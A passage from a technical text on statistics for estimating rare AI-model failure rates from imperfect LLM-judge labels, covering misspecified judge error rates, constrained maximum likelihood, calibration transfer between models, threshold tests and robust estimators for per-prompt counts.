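The corrections above need a TPR and an FPR that hold for the outputs under study. An evaluator who takes them from an old test, another model or a gold set that is unrepresentative by chance is fitting a misspecified model. The maximum likelihood estimate then converges to a wrong failure rate, and more data only narrow the interval around it. When failures are rare, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the FPR can double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

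### What the estimate converges to

Let p be the share of outputs that the judge really flags in the long run, and let q(θ) be the share that the assumed error model predicts for a failure rate θ. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood per output approaches

p × log q(θ) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q(θ)),

and the MLE approaches the θ that makes this expression largest. The same θ minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

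divergence = p × log(p / q(θ)) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q(θ))).

The sum of the two expressions does not depend on θ, so increasing one decreases the other. The divergence is zero when q(θ) equals p and positive otherwise.

This holds well beyond yes-or-no labels. Under mild conditions, the MLE of a misspecified model converges to the pseudo-true value, which is the parameter value whose predicted distribution is closest to the real one in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the true value if the model is correct, but otherwise it generally differs. The divergence doesn't depend on the sample size, so a larger sample reduces the scatter of the estimates around the pseudo-true value without changing that value.

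### The running example with the wrong false-positive rate

The judge in the running example has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.5%, and it flags 0.59% of outputs from a model that fails 0.1% of the time. Suppose the evaluator has only the judge's labels and assumes the correct TPR but a slightly wrong FPR:

| Assumed FPR | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval, 100,000 outputs | 95% interval, 10 million outputs |
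|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.21% | 0.16% to 0.26% | 0.206% to 0.217% |
| 0.5% (correct) | 0.10% | 0.05% to 0.15% | 0.095% to 0.105% |
| 0.6% | −0.01%, cut to 0 | 0 to 0.04% | entirely below 0 |

With an assumed FPR of 0.4%, the estimate is about twice the true failure rate, and the interval excludes the true rate at either sample size. The fit is still perfect, because an FPR of 0.4% with a failure rate of 0.21% predicts exactly as many flags as an FPR of 0.5% with a failure rate of 0.1%. No test on the judge's labels alone can distinguish the two.

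An assumed FPR of 0.6% can be detected as wrong from the data, because at that rate even a model that never failed would draw more flags than the judge raised. But the shortfall is so small that it takes about two million outputs to reach two standard errors. Until then, the evaluator sees an unremarkable estimate of zero. Setting the FPR too high is the more dangerous mistake for safety, since it makes a model look better than it is.

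Errors in the TPR affect the estimate much less than errors in the FPR. If the evaluator assumes a TPR of 80% instead of 90%, the estimate rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, and even an assumed TPR of 50% gives only 0.18%. But to keep the estimate within 10% of the truth, the evaluator must know the FPR to within 0.009 percentage points. Measuring it with a standard error that small requires gold labels for about 620,000 harmless outputs. A random gold set of that size would also contain about 620 failures, so the evaluator could estimate the failure rate by counting them, with a relative standard error of 4%.

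### Constrained maximum likelihood

Evaluators often know a judge's error rates roughly but not exactly. Shen and colleagues use this knowledge in constrained maximum likelihood. The method maximises the same joint likelihood of gold and judge labels as the unconstrained version, but restricts the judge's TPR and FPR to set intervals.

Their implementation computes the intervals from the gold set. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every value of the TPR is equally likely, and finds the range that contains the TPR with 75% probability given the gold labels. It does the same for the FPR. The typical gold set in the running example, with 10 failures and 9,990 harmless outputs, gives an interval of 71% to 94% for the TPR and 0.43% to 0.59% for the FPR. The search then moves all three parameters in small steps toward higher likelihood. If a step takes the TPR or FPR outside its interval,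 the search moves it back to the edge.

In that typical sample the constraints change nothing, because the unconstrained estimates already lie inside the intervals. They matter when the judge-only labels imply an FPR well away from the one in the gold set. In the unlucky gold set, with 61 false flags instead of 50, the unconstrained estimate of the FPR is 0.523%, just below the interval's lower end of 0.531%. Holding the FPR at 0.531% lowers the estimated failure rate from 0.087% to 0.083%, slightly further from the truth, because the extra false flags in the gold set shift the interval upwards.

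#### The bias and variance theorems

A full theory of the interval version is difficult, so Shen and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which each interval shrinks to a single assumed value. If both values are correct, the variance in large samples is

variance = θ(1 − θ)/m × 1/[1 + (n/m) × ρ²],

where m is the number of gold labels, n the number of outputs with only a judge label, and ρ² the squared correlation between the two kinds of label. With 10,000 gold labels and 100,000 judge labels, the standard error in the running example falls to 0.021 percentage points, compared with 0.030 for the unconstrained MLE. Exact knowledge of the judge is clearly worth having.

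If the assumed values are wrong, the variance still shrinks as the sample grows, but a bias remains. For small errors, their result rearranges to

bias ≈ −w × [θ × (error in TPR) + (1 − θ) × (error in FPR)] / (TPR − FPR).

Here w = (n/m)ρ² / [1 + (n/m)ρ²] is the share of the information about θ that comes from the judge-only labels. In the running example, w is 0.58.

At a failure rate of 0.1%, the square bracket multiplies an error in the TPR by 0.001 and an error in the FPR by 0.999, so the FPR matters far more. This is because a wrong FPR miscounts flags among all the harmless outputs, while a wrong TPR miscounts them only among the few failures. When failures are common, the TPR error gets the larger weight. The two errors can also cancel, for example when the evaluator sets the TPR too high and the FPR very slightly too low.

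Gold labels reduce the bias but do not remove it. In the running example, with ten judge labels per gold label, the estimate converges to 0.18% if the evaluator fixes the FPR at 0.4%, compared with 0.21% without gold labels. If the FPR is fixed at 0.6%, the estimate converges to 0.055%, compared with zero without gold labels. Adding judge labels increases the bias because it raises w. With a hundred judge labels per gold label, the two limits are 0.208% and 0.020%.

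#### When the unconstrained estimator wins

Fixing the error rates lowers the mean squared error as long as the variance it removes exceeds the squared bias it adds. The variance reduction shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size but the bias does not shrink, so the unconstrained MLE eventually has the lower error unless the assumed values happen to give no bias. At ten judge labels per gold label, an assumed FPR that is wrong by 0.05 percentage points makes the constrained estimator worse beyond about 4,400 gold labels. If the FPR is wrong by only 0.02 points, this happens beyond about 27,000.

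In the running example with 10,000 gold labels, fixing the FPR helps only if the assumed value is within about 0.033 percentage points of the truth. The FPR estimated from the gold labels has a standard error of 0.07 points, so the evaluator would need outside knowledge of the FPR at least twice as accurate as an estimate from 10,000 human labels.

### How much the constraints help in experiments

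Shen and colleagues tested the interval version on two main real datasets. In the first, Jigsaw, a small language model classified online comments as toxic or not, and a "failure" was a wrong classification rather than a harmful output. Llama-3.1-8B was the judge. Constrained maximum likelihood cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and the efficient estimator. A stratified version cut it by up to about 23%. This version splits the outputs into three groups by the judge's confidence and fits separate error rates for each group.

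In the second dataset, SafeRLHF, the failures were unsafe responses from Alpaca-7B, and Llama-3.3-70B was the judge. The basic method again cut the mean squared error by about 9%, and the stratified method cut it by more than 30% when gold labels were scarce. If the mean squared error is inversely proportional to the number of gold labels, a 9% cut is equivalent to having about 10% more gold labels, and a 30% cut to having about 40% more.

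These gains should fade as the gold set grows. The joint likelihood already includes all the information in intervals computed from the gold set, and the unconstrained MLE already has the smallest large-sample variance that those data allow. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover using the gold labels both to compute the intervals and in the likelihood.

Neither dataset resembles the problem of estimating a failure rate near one in a thousand. In Jigsaw, the failures are the mistakes of a half-billion-parameter classifier, and SafeRLHF contains an early model's responses, collected specifically for safety labelling. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same classifier was wrong 41% of the time on a third dataset, of hateful and offensive tweets. The paper's main simulations used failure rates between 40% and 60%.

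One further simulation by Shen and colleagues used a failure rate of 1%. The judge was excellent, with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, and it labelled 10,000 outputs. With 25, 50 or 100 gold labels, the average estimate was still between 1.8% and 2.1%, about twice the true rate. With 100 gold labels, the root-mean-square error was 7.7 percentage points, whereas ignoring the judge and counting the failures among those 100 labels would give an error of 1.0 percentage points.

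An error so much larger than the average estimate implies that a few of the 1,000 runs gave estimates that were far off. At a failure rate of 2%, the same judge and 100 gold labels gave an error of 1.2 points, slightly less than the 1.4 points from counting. So the method can work at low rates, but it becomes erratic when the gold set contains only one or two failures. At a failure rate of 1%, 37% of gold sets of 100 outputs contain no failures. The interval for the TPR then comes entirely from the prior and runs from 12.5% to 87.5%, which excludes the judge's true TPR.

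### Errors that depend on the output

Real judges make most of their mistakes on hard cases. The average TPR and FPR from a random gold set still give the right overall failure rate, but they can give the wrong rate for a subset of the data.

Suppose half the outputs in the running example answer coding questions and half are fiction, and the model fails 0.1% of the time on both. The judge has an FPR of 0.2% on code and 0.8% on fiction, so its average is still 0.5%. An evaluator who corrects both halves with that average estimates a failure rate of −0.23% for code and 0.43% for fiction. With 50,000 outputs in each half, the difference is about twelve standard errors, and it comes entirely from the judge's unequal FPRs. If the evaluator then sets the negative estimate to zero, the average of the two halves rises from the correct 0.10% to 0.22%.

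Analyses that relate failures to features of the prompt run the same risk, as do similar analyses in medicine. When Luan and colleagues corrected for misreported farm injuries, the correction added enough variance to raise the total error in small samples, even though their error model was right. A wrong error model would have added bias as well. For example, if men and women had differed in how often they reported injuries that never happened, a correction that used the same false positive rate for both would have attributed some of that difference to the risk of injury.

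The natural remedy is to fit separate error rates to each group, as the stratified method does. In simulations where the judge's FPR was 5% in one group and 15% in the other, this method reduced mean squared error more than the unstratified version. Its advantage depended partly on assigning more gold labels to groups where the judge seemed uncertain. When Shen and colleagues instead assigned gold labels in proportion to group size, the methods differed less on Jigsaw.

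When failures are rare, such splits leave few failures in each group. The gold set in the running example contains ten failures, so three groups would have about three each if the failures were evenly spread. The method also needs groups that capture the variation in the judge's error rates. If the judge wrongly flags crime fiction with high confidence, those errors fall within the high-confidence group, where the model still assumes one constant FPR.

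### Errors shared by the outputs of one prompt

A likelihood that multiplies the probabilities of individual outputs assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the mistakes cluster by prompt, the stated precision of the estimate is far too high.

In the earlier case of 1,000 prompts with 100 outputs each, all 500 false flags fall on five prompts. Even with the exact TPR and FPR, the corrected failure rate has a standard error of about 0.25 percentage points. The model that assumes independent errors gives a standard error of 0.027 percentage points.

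Clustered mistakes do even more damage in the gold set. Suppose the reviewer labels all 10,000 outputs from 100 further prompts, and the ten real failures are scattered among them. There is a 61% chance that none of these prompts confuses the judge. In that case the reviewer finds no false flags, and the estimated FPR is zero. With a typical judge-only set, plug-in Rogan–Gladen then gives 0.65%, and the joint MLE, which uses the fact that every flag in the gold set was correct, gives 0.55%. If one of the prompts confuses the judge, the estimated FPR is 1%, plug-in Rogan–Gladen goes negative, and the joint MLE gives 0.06%. The gold labels alone give 0.10% in both cases.

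The evaluator can catch this problem by comparing the judge's apparent rate in the gold set with its apparent rate elsewhere. In the case without false flags, these rates are 0.09% and 0.59%, a gap that independent errors would almost never produce. Spreading the 10,000 gold labels over 10,000 different prompts prevents most of the damage to the estimated FPR. For the interval, Fiedler recommends the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data. Fiedler stresses that the resampling must match the design of the evaluation. Here that means drawing whole prompts with all their outputs.

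### Calibration carried from one model to another

Measuring a judge's error rates on one model and reusing them for the next saves on expensive gold labels. Lee and colleagues showed that this works if the judge's TPR and FPR are the same for both models, whatever the models' failure rates are. Fiedler studied the case where the TPR and FPR differ between models.

If the evaluator corrects model A with error rates measured on model B, the bias in large samples is

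bias = [θ_A × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − θ_A) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)] / (TPR_B − FPR_B).

Fiedler derives this for accuracy rather than failure, but the algebra is the same. PPI++ does not avoid the problem, because with gold labels from another model it is unbiased only if its weight λ equals 1/(TPR − FPR), which makes it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

For the case study, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice exam questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Two judge models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, received each model's reasoning without its final answer and labelled whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions formed the calibration set, and the rest formed the test set. The shared calibration used gold labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma 3 a new model without gold labels.

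In biology, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The comparisons came out as follows, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, judged by Mistral Large | Gemma 3 minus Qwen, judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
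| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

The shared correction made the comparison much worse than no correction, and ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. One correction could not suit both models because, with a wrong answer counted as a failure, Mistral Large wrongly failed 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. PPI++ with separate gold labels for each model got the order right but overstated the gap. With Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the PPI++ interval only just included the true gap.

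Fiedler proposes comparing the judge's J, which is TPR minus FPR, across the two models before using one calibration for both. This check clearly flagged a problem on biology questions, but it can miss one when differences in TPR and FPR offset each other. On engineering questions judged by Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 ahead of Qwen by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. The judge caught 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, a difference too large to be chance, but it also raised somewhat fewer false alarms on Gemma 3, which reduced the difference in J.

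Failures were common in the math and biology tests, at 23% to 28% of answers. When failures are rare, the bias formula reduces to the difference between the two FPRs divided by J, so the evaluator should compare FPRs rather than J. The new model described earlier fails as often as its predecessor but writes twice as many borderline outputs, which raises the FPR from 0.5% to 0.9%. Correcting with the old rates gives an estimated failure rate of 0.55%, more than five times the true rate.

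Checking for a smaller shift takes many gold labels. A difference of 0.1 percentage points between two FPRs near 0.5% is enough to double the estimate of a 0.1% failure rate. The evaluator needs about 40,000 gold labels per model for that difference to equal two standard errors. A random gold set of that size contains about 40 failures, enough to estimate the failure rate directly with a relative standard error of 16%. Checking that the old calibration is safe to reuse therefore takes as many gold labels as measuring the new model directly.

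### Testing whether the failure rate is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a limit L, such as 0.2%. *Noisy but Valid* gives a test for this that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The test assumes that the failure rate is at or above L and certifies the model only if the data contradict this.

The evaluator first estimates the TPR and FPR from m₁ failures and m₀ harmless outputs in the gold set. These give the apparent rate that a model exactly at the limit would have, L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L. The model passes if its apparent rate on n judge-labelled outputs is below

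L′ − 1.645 × √[L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀].

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% risk of certifying a model that is at the limit. The last two terms widen the margin when the gold set is small.

Feng and colleagues' theorem bounds the risk by 5% plus error terms that shrink like 1/√n, 1/√m₁ and 1/√m₀, with unspecified constants in front of them. They describe the result as a finite-sample guarantee, but with ten failures in the gold set, 1/√m₁ is 0.32, so the theorem does not guarantee a risk near 5%. They also warn that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures and suggest exact binomial bounds as a future improvement.

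The proof also assumes that the gold labels are correct, that both sets are independent random samples from the same source, and that the judge's mistakes are independent given the true labels. Using calibration data from another model violates the second assumption, and prompt-level errors violate the third.

In experiments on Jigsaw, SafeRLHF and the tweet dataset, the test kept false certifications at about the intended 5%. Two examples from the tweets show how much estimates from small gold sets can vary. The classifier's true failure rate was 41%, above the 30% limit, so the test should not have certified it. With one gold set of 25 tweets, the judge's estimated FPR was 53%, and the test wrongly certified the classifier. With another 25 tweets, the estimate was zero, and the test correctly refused to certify it. Feng and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not indicate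 how often such errors occur.

For rare failures, the test has little power. With the running example's judge, 10,000 gold labels and a limit of 0.2%, it would certify a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% about 31% of the time. A direct test that counts only failures in the gold set would certify it about 79% of the time. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge-based test is more powerful. In this example, it requires an FPR below about 0.045%, but the judge's actual FPR is 0.5%. In their experiments, tests based on PPI also usually had more power than their own test, which they recommend mainly because it shows how the judge's error rates affect the decision.

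They also tried narrowing the test's margin by restricting the TPR and FPR to ranges the evaluator already believes in. This raised the power, most of all with fewer than 50 gold labels, but the guarantee then depends on the ranges being right. If the evaluator in the running example fixed the FPR at 0.7%, the test would certify a model with a true failure rate of 0.3%, above the 0.2% limit, about 97% of the time. With more judge labels, it would do so almost every time.

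## Bounded-influence estimates of a single rate and of counts per prompt

The corrections above depend on the judge's error rates, which an evaluator may not know. Robust estimators don't need those rates, because they reduce the influence of any observation that fits the assumed model badly. But for a single rate estimated from yes-or-no labels, the main robust methods give exactly the same answer as maximum likelihood. The two approaches can differ when the evaluator samples each prompt many times, because a prompt with 40 flags in 50 answers stands out among prompts with one flag or none. Discounting that prompt improves the estimate if the judge flagged its answers wrongly, but leaves out most of the failures if the flags were correct.

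### One rate from yes-or-no labels

The apparent rate is the mean of labels that are either 0 or 1. If the rate is p, the influence function of this mean is 1 − p for a flag and −p for a pass, so its size never exceeds 1. The apparent rate therefore has bounded influence, unlike the mean of a quantity that can take any value. Changing one of 100,000 labels moves the estimate by 0.001 percentage points.

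This bound is little help when failures are rare, because a share ε of false flags can still raise the apparent rate by almost ε.

Ruckstuhl and Welsh (2001), in *Robust fitting of the binomial model*, concluded that the MLE is already quite robust. They found that another estimator can improve on it for counts of several trials, but not for single trials.

A short proof shows why two popular robust methods gain nothing on single trials. The first minimises the density power divergence, a measure of the distance between the observed shares g(x) of each outcome x and the shares f(x) that the model predicts:

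d = Σ [f(x)^(1+α) − (1 + 1/α) × f(x)^α × g(x) + (1/α) × g(x)^(1+α)].

The tuning constant α, usually between 0 and 1, sets the degree of robustness. As α approaches 0, the divergence becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the estimator becomes the MLE. At α = 1, the divergence is the sum of squared differences between f and g.

For a yes-or-no label, the model predicts a share θ of flags and 1 − θ of passes. Let p̂ be the observed share of flags. The derivative of the divergence with respect to θ is then

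(1 + α) × (θ − p̂) × [θ^(α−1) + (1 − θ)^(α−1)].

The term in square brackets is positive for every θ between 0 and 1, so the divergence falls until θ reaches p̂ and rises afterwards. Its minimum is therefore at p̂ for every α. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (Martín, 2026), a paper on the lifetimes of devices under stress, gives a general equation for any number of categories, from which the same result follows.

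The second method uses the γ-divergence, which Hung, Jou and Huang (2016) apply to mislabelled data in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*. The estimator maximises

Σ g(x) × f(x)^γ / [Σ f(x)^(1+γ)]^(γ/(1+γ)),

where γ plays the same role as α. For a yes-or-no label, the derivative of this expression has the same sign as p̂ − θ, so the maximum is again at p̂.

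Both proofs work because the model is saturated. There are only two outcomes, and for any split between them, some value of θ matches it exactly. Each divergence is smallest when the model matches the data, so minimizing it gives that value of θ.

Hung and colleagues show that contamination has almost no effect on the fit if the statistical model gives it a very low probability near the true parameter value. When the model has a single failure rate of 0.1%, however, it gives false flags and real failures the same 0.1% probability, so the method discounts both equally and still arrives at the contaminated proportion. In regression, the method can also use each prompt's features to determine whether a flag is plausible.

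An evaluator can still subtract a known false-positive rate from the apparent rate, but making the proportion "robust" first contributes nothing.

### What repeated samples add

Suppose the evaluator instead samples each of n prompts m times and counts the flags per prompt. If every answer has the same chance p of being flagged, independently of the others, these counts follow a binomial distribution. This model has one parameter but m + 1 possible counts, so it is no longer saturated and cannot fit every pattern of counts exactly.

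Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, derive how much this helps when a share ε of the counts is arbitrary. Apart from constant factors, the best estimator of p has an error of about

√(p(1 − p)/m) × (1/√n + ε) + (1/m) × (1/n + ε).

With p = 0.1% and ε = 0.5%, the terms that involve ε add up to about 0.52 percentage points for single trials (m = 1) and 0.012 points for 50 samples per prompt, which is more than forty times smaller. However, the bound applies to the rate p on prompts that follow the statistical model, not to the average over all prompts, including the unusual ones.

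Counts per prompt help only if the judge's mistakes cluster. If the judge in the running example makes independent mistakes at constant rates, every answer has a 0.59% chance of being flagged, and the counts follow a binomial distribution with that rate. A robust estimator then returns about 0.59%, just as the MLE does.

The result is very different in the earlier case of 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each, where all the false flags fall on five prompts. If the model's real failures are spread evenly over the other prompts, a robust fit gives almost no weight to the five with false flags and estimates a rate of about 0.09%, close to the true rate of 0.1%. It needs no gold labels or knowledge of the false-positive rate. The estimate is slightly low because the judge missed some failures.

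### How the density power divergence discounts a count

For counts per prompt, the minimum of the density power divergence satisfies

average over prompts of f(k)^α × (k − mp) = Σ f(j)^(1+α) × (j − mp).

On the left, k is a prompt's number of flags, and f(k) is the probability of that number under the fitted binomial model. k − mp is the excess over the expected number of flags. The weight f(k)^α is close to 1 for a very common count and close to 0 for an implausible one. The sum on the right, over all possible counts j, is the value the left side would have on average if the model were correct. Including it prevents the weights from biasing the estimate on clean data. With α = 0, all weights are 1, the right side is zero, and the solution is the pooled rate, which is all flags divided by all answers.

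Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, apply the same weighting to regression. They show that it bounds the influence of each observation in most generalised linear models when α is above 0, because an extreme observation's probability shrinks faster than its excess grows.

Here are the weights at α = 0.5 for 50 answers per prompt and a flag rate of 0.1%. The last two columns use the influence function to approximate how far one prompt among 200 moves each estimate, in percentage points:

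| Flags out of 50 | Probability | Weight | Effect on the pooled rate | Effect on the robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1% | 0.98 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| 1 | 4.8% | 0.22 | +0.0095 | +0.0103 |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.03 | +0.0195 | +0.0043 |
| 3 | 0.002% | 0.004 | +0.0295 | +0.0021 |
| 40 | about 10^−110 | about 10^−55 | +0.40 | +0.0015 |

A prompt with 40 flags barely moves the robust estimate, as intended. But a prompt with two flags also moves it less than a prompt with one, because the expected number of flags per prompt is only 0.05 and the method already downweights a count of two as a likely outlier.

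On clean data with α = 0.5, the estimator has an efficiency of about 94% for these counts, so it needs only about 6% more prompts than the MLE for the same precision. The loss is small because nearly all the counts are 0 or 1, and the robust method and maximum likelihood almost agree on those two values alone.

#### The example with 12 trials

Roy, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, give an example with increasing contamination. Each observation is the number of successes in 12 trials, and the true success probability is 0.5. They replace a share ε of this distribution with observations of 12 successes out of 12, the most damaging value possible.

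The MLE is the overall share of successes, so it rises linearly with the contaminated share ε, as 0.5 + 0.5ε. It is 0.55 at 10% contamination and 0.65 at 30%. For α near 1, the density power estimate stays near 0.5 until about half of the observations are bad, then jumps to nearly 1. At that point the bad observations are in the majority, and a success probability near 1 fits them better than 0.5 fits the rest.

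Roy and colleagues also prove general lower bounds on the breakdown point, but the conditions for those theorems do not hold for binomial counts, because the counts are bounded. Their evidence for binomial counts is the numerical calculation.

The example favours robust estimation because good and bad observations are easy to separate. With a success probability of 0.5, twelve successes out of twelve happen about once in 4,000 observations, while counts from 3 to 9 are ordinary. For rare failures, the ordinary range is just 0 and 1, and any prompt on which the model fails repeatedly lies outside it.

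### E-estimators

Ruckstuhl and Welsh proposed their own robust method for binomial counts, which they called E-estimation. It looks at how many prompts share each count instead of weighting prompts one at a time. For every count k, it compares the observed share of prompts g(k) with the predicted share f(k). As Kim (2023) sets out in *Application of the Cramer-von Mises type optimization to a binomial distribution*, the estimator minimises the sum over k of f(k) × ρ(g(k)/f(k)), where ρ depends on two constants, c₁ and c₂:

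- ρ(x) = x log x if x lies between c₁ and c₂;
- ρ(x) = (log c₁ + 1)x − c₁ if x is below c₁;
- ρ(x) = (log c₂ + 1)x − c₂ if x is above c₂.

The first line alone would give maximum likelihood. The other two replace the curve with straight lines, much as Huber's estimator does for continuous data. As a result, the estimator solves the usual likelihood equation with adjusted shares. It lowers the observed share of a count to c₂ times the predicted share if the observed share is above that limit, and raises it to c₁ times the predicted share if it is below that one.

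For example, let c₂ be 1.6, and suppose one prompt in 200 has 40 flags out of 50. The observed share of such prompts is 0.5%, but the predicted share at a flag rate of 0.1% is about 10^−110. The prompt therefore enters the equation with a share of about 1.6 × 10^−110 and has almost no effect on the estimate.

*Robust Estimation and Inference for Categorical Data* (Welz, 2024) extends these estimators to other kinds of categorical data and describes their unusual theory. If c₂ is above 1, the E-estimator has the same influence function as the MLE. In large samples it is also as precise as the MLE on clean data, as standard theory predicts. The same theory implies that the two are equally vulnerable to contamination, which is misleading.

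The influence function shows none of the protection, because it describes only the effect of very small contamination. In the example above, the cap takes effect once the share of prompts with 40 flags exceeds roughly 10^−110, which is smaller than any positive share a real dataset could contain.

If c₂ is exactly 1, the influence function improves on that of the MLE, but on clean data the estimator no longer has a normal distribution in large samples, although it does on contaminated data. The usual standard errors are therefore least trustworthy on clean data.

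Kim simulated modest samples in which each observation was a count out of 10 trials with a true success rate of 0.3. With 100 clean observations, the root-mean-square error was 0.0148 for the MLE and 0.0170 for the E-estimator, so the E-estimator had not yet reached its theoretical full efficiency. When each observation had a 1% chance of being replaced by 10 out of 10, the error was 0.0173 for the MLE and 0.0166 for the E-estimator. With only 20 observations and the same contamination, the MLE was still more accurate, at 0.0371 against 0.0407. Kim's own method, which compares cumulative distributions, was more accurate than both on the contaminated data.

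Welz reports a much larger gain under heavier contamination. The simulation drew 1,000 counts from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4.2 and replaced up to 30% of them with zeros. Replacing 30% lowers the average count, which is the MLE, by about 1.26. The two E-estimators had almost no bias.

In that simulation, the extra zeros stood out because only 1.5% of the counts should have been zero under the model. With 50 answers per prompt and a failure rate of 0.1%, about 95% of prompts have zero flags even without missed failures. If the judge misses every failure on some prompts, the extra zeros don't stand out, and no robust fit corrects for them. For rare failures, robust fits therefore protect against mislabelling almost entirely by discounting flags, which lowers the estimate.

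### One dataset with two explanations

Suppose an evaluator samples 200 prompts 50 times each. Ten prompts have one flag, 189 have none, and the last one has 40. There are 50 flags among 10,000 answers, so the pooled rate is 0.5%. The robust estimates are all close to the rate on the other 199 prompts:

| Estimator | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled rate (binomial MLE) | 0.500% |
| Density power divergence, α = 0.1 | 0.102% |
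| Density power divergence, α = 0.5 | 0.106% |
| Density power divergence, α = 1 | 0.109% |
| γ-divergence, γ = 0.5 | 0.105% |
| E-estimator, c₂ = 1.6, no lower limit | 0.101% |

For simplicity, assume that the ten scattered flags are correct and that the judge missed no failures. The 40 flags on the last prompt could still have two different causes.

If the prompt is harmless but confuses the judge, like the earlier request for the plot of a crime novel, then the model failed ten times in 10,000 answers. Its failure rate on this sample is 0.1%, so the robust estimate is right and the pooled rate is five times too high.

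The prompt might instead be a request for dangerous instructions, worded in a way that gets past the model's safety training 80% of the time. Then all 50 flags are real failures, and the pooled rate of 0.5% is right. The robust estimate is five times too low, and it leaves out the prompt that the developer most needs to know about.

The labels are identical in both cases, so no calculation on them alone can tell which explanation is true.

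Tuning the estimator from the data does not resolve the ambiguity either. Martín describes a common procedure that chooses the tuning constant by minimising an estimated mean squared error. It measures the bias of each candidate as its distance from a robust pilot estimate, such as the one with α = 0.5. In this dataset, the pilot is 0.106%, so the pooled rate has a large estimated bias and the procedure rejects it. Rejecting the pooled rate is correct if the judge misfired, but the procedure would also reject it if the failures were real.

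#### When real failures look like outliers

The second explanation is realistic because failure rates differ greatly between prompts. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed on some requests even without random sampling, while about a quarter of the requests produced no failure in 10,000 random samples. A model that gives every prompt the same rate is badly wrong for such data, and a robust fit discounts the prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities.

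The density power estimate also discounts prompts with far fewer than 40 flags out of 50. Suppose ten of the 200 prompts have five flags each and the other 190 have none. The pooled rate is again 0.5%, but the density power estimate is 0.095% with α = 0.1 and about 0.005%, a hundredth of the pooled rate, with α = 0.5. Five flags on one prompt are implausible at any low rate, so the fit relies on the 190 prompts without flags and treats the other 5% as contamination. If those flags are correct, the robust estimate has removed nearly all the failures.

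A robust estimate can still have some value when the failures are real. Suppose that in the full population, one prompt in 200 has an elicitation probability of 80%, and all others have 0.1%. The true failure rate is 0.5%. A fresh sample of 200 prompts contains none of the high-probability prompts 37% of the time, but it may contain two or three. The pooled rate is correct on average, but its standard error is 0.40 percentage points. The usual binomial formula, which does not account for the differences between prompts, gives only 0.07.

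The robust estimate stays near 0.1% in almost every sample, which is about 0.40 points too low. With 200 prompts, the two estimators therefore have about the same mean squared error. With fewer, the robust estimate is more accurate because it varies much less from sample to sample. With 2,000 prompts, the pooled rate's error falls to about 0.13 points, while the robust estimate's error stays at 0.40. In this example, the pooled rate is more accurate once the evaluator expects more than one dangerous prompt in the sample.

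Mean squared error penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, though. For a safety decision, an estimate that is consistently too low is worse than one that varies around the true value.

### Models that let prompts differ

One could reply that the binomial model is too rigid, and that if prompts have different rates, the evaluator should model the differences instead of treating them as contamination. The standard choice is the beta-binomial model, which assumes that each prompt has its own flag rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1). The number of flags on a prompt is then binomial with that prompt's rate. The model has two parameters, one for the average rate and one for how much the rates vary.

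A maximum-likelihood fit of the beta-binomial model to the dataset with one 40-flag prompt gives an average rate of about 0.7%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 1.8%. The interval is wide because much of the estimate depends on a single prompt. It reflects the uncertainty better than the binomial interval around the pooled rate, which runs from 0.36% to 0.64%. Under the beta-binomial model, a prompt has a probability of about one in 20,000 of getting exactly 40 flags, which is still low but far more plausible than under the binomial model.

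The estimate depends on the shape of the beta distribution, which fits these data poorly. The fitted model predicts about three prompts with exactly one flag and about eight with more, but the data contain ten with exactly one and one with more. A mixture of two groups, with most prompts at a rate of about 0.1% and a few at 80%, fits much better. Its average rate is 0.5%, the same as the pooled rate.

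An evaluator could even allow any distribution of counts across prompts. That model is saturated, like the one for a single yes-or-no label, so minimising the density power divergence would return the observed distribution, whose average gives the pooled rate. Robust estimation can downweight a prompt only if the model restricts the distribution of counts, and the downweighting gets weaker as the model lets rates vary more realistically between prompts.

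These models are only a partial solution because they describe flags, not failures. If the AI model really fails on the 40-flag prompt, the beta-binomial model correctly keeps that prompt in the estimate. If the judge flagged those responses by mistake, the beta-binomial estimate of 0.7% is seven times the true rate, which makes it less accurate than the pooled rate and much less accurate than the robust estimate.

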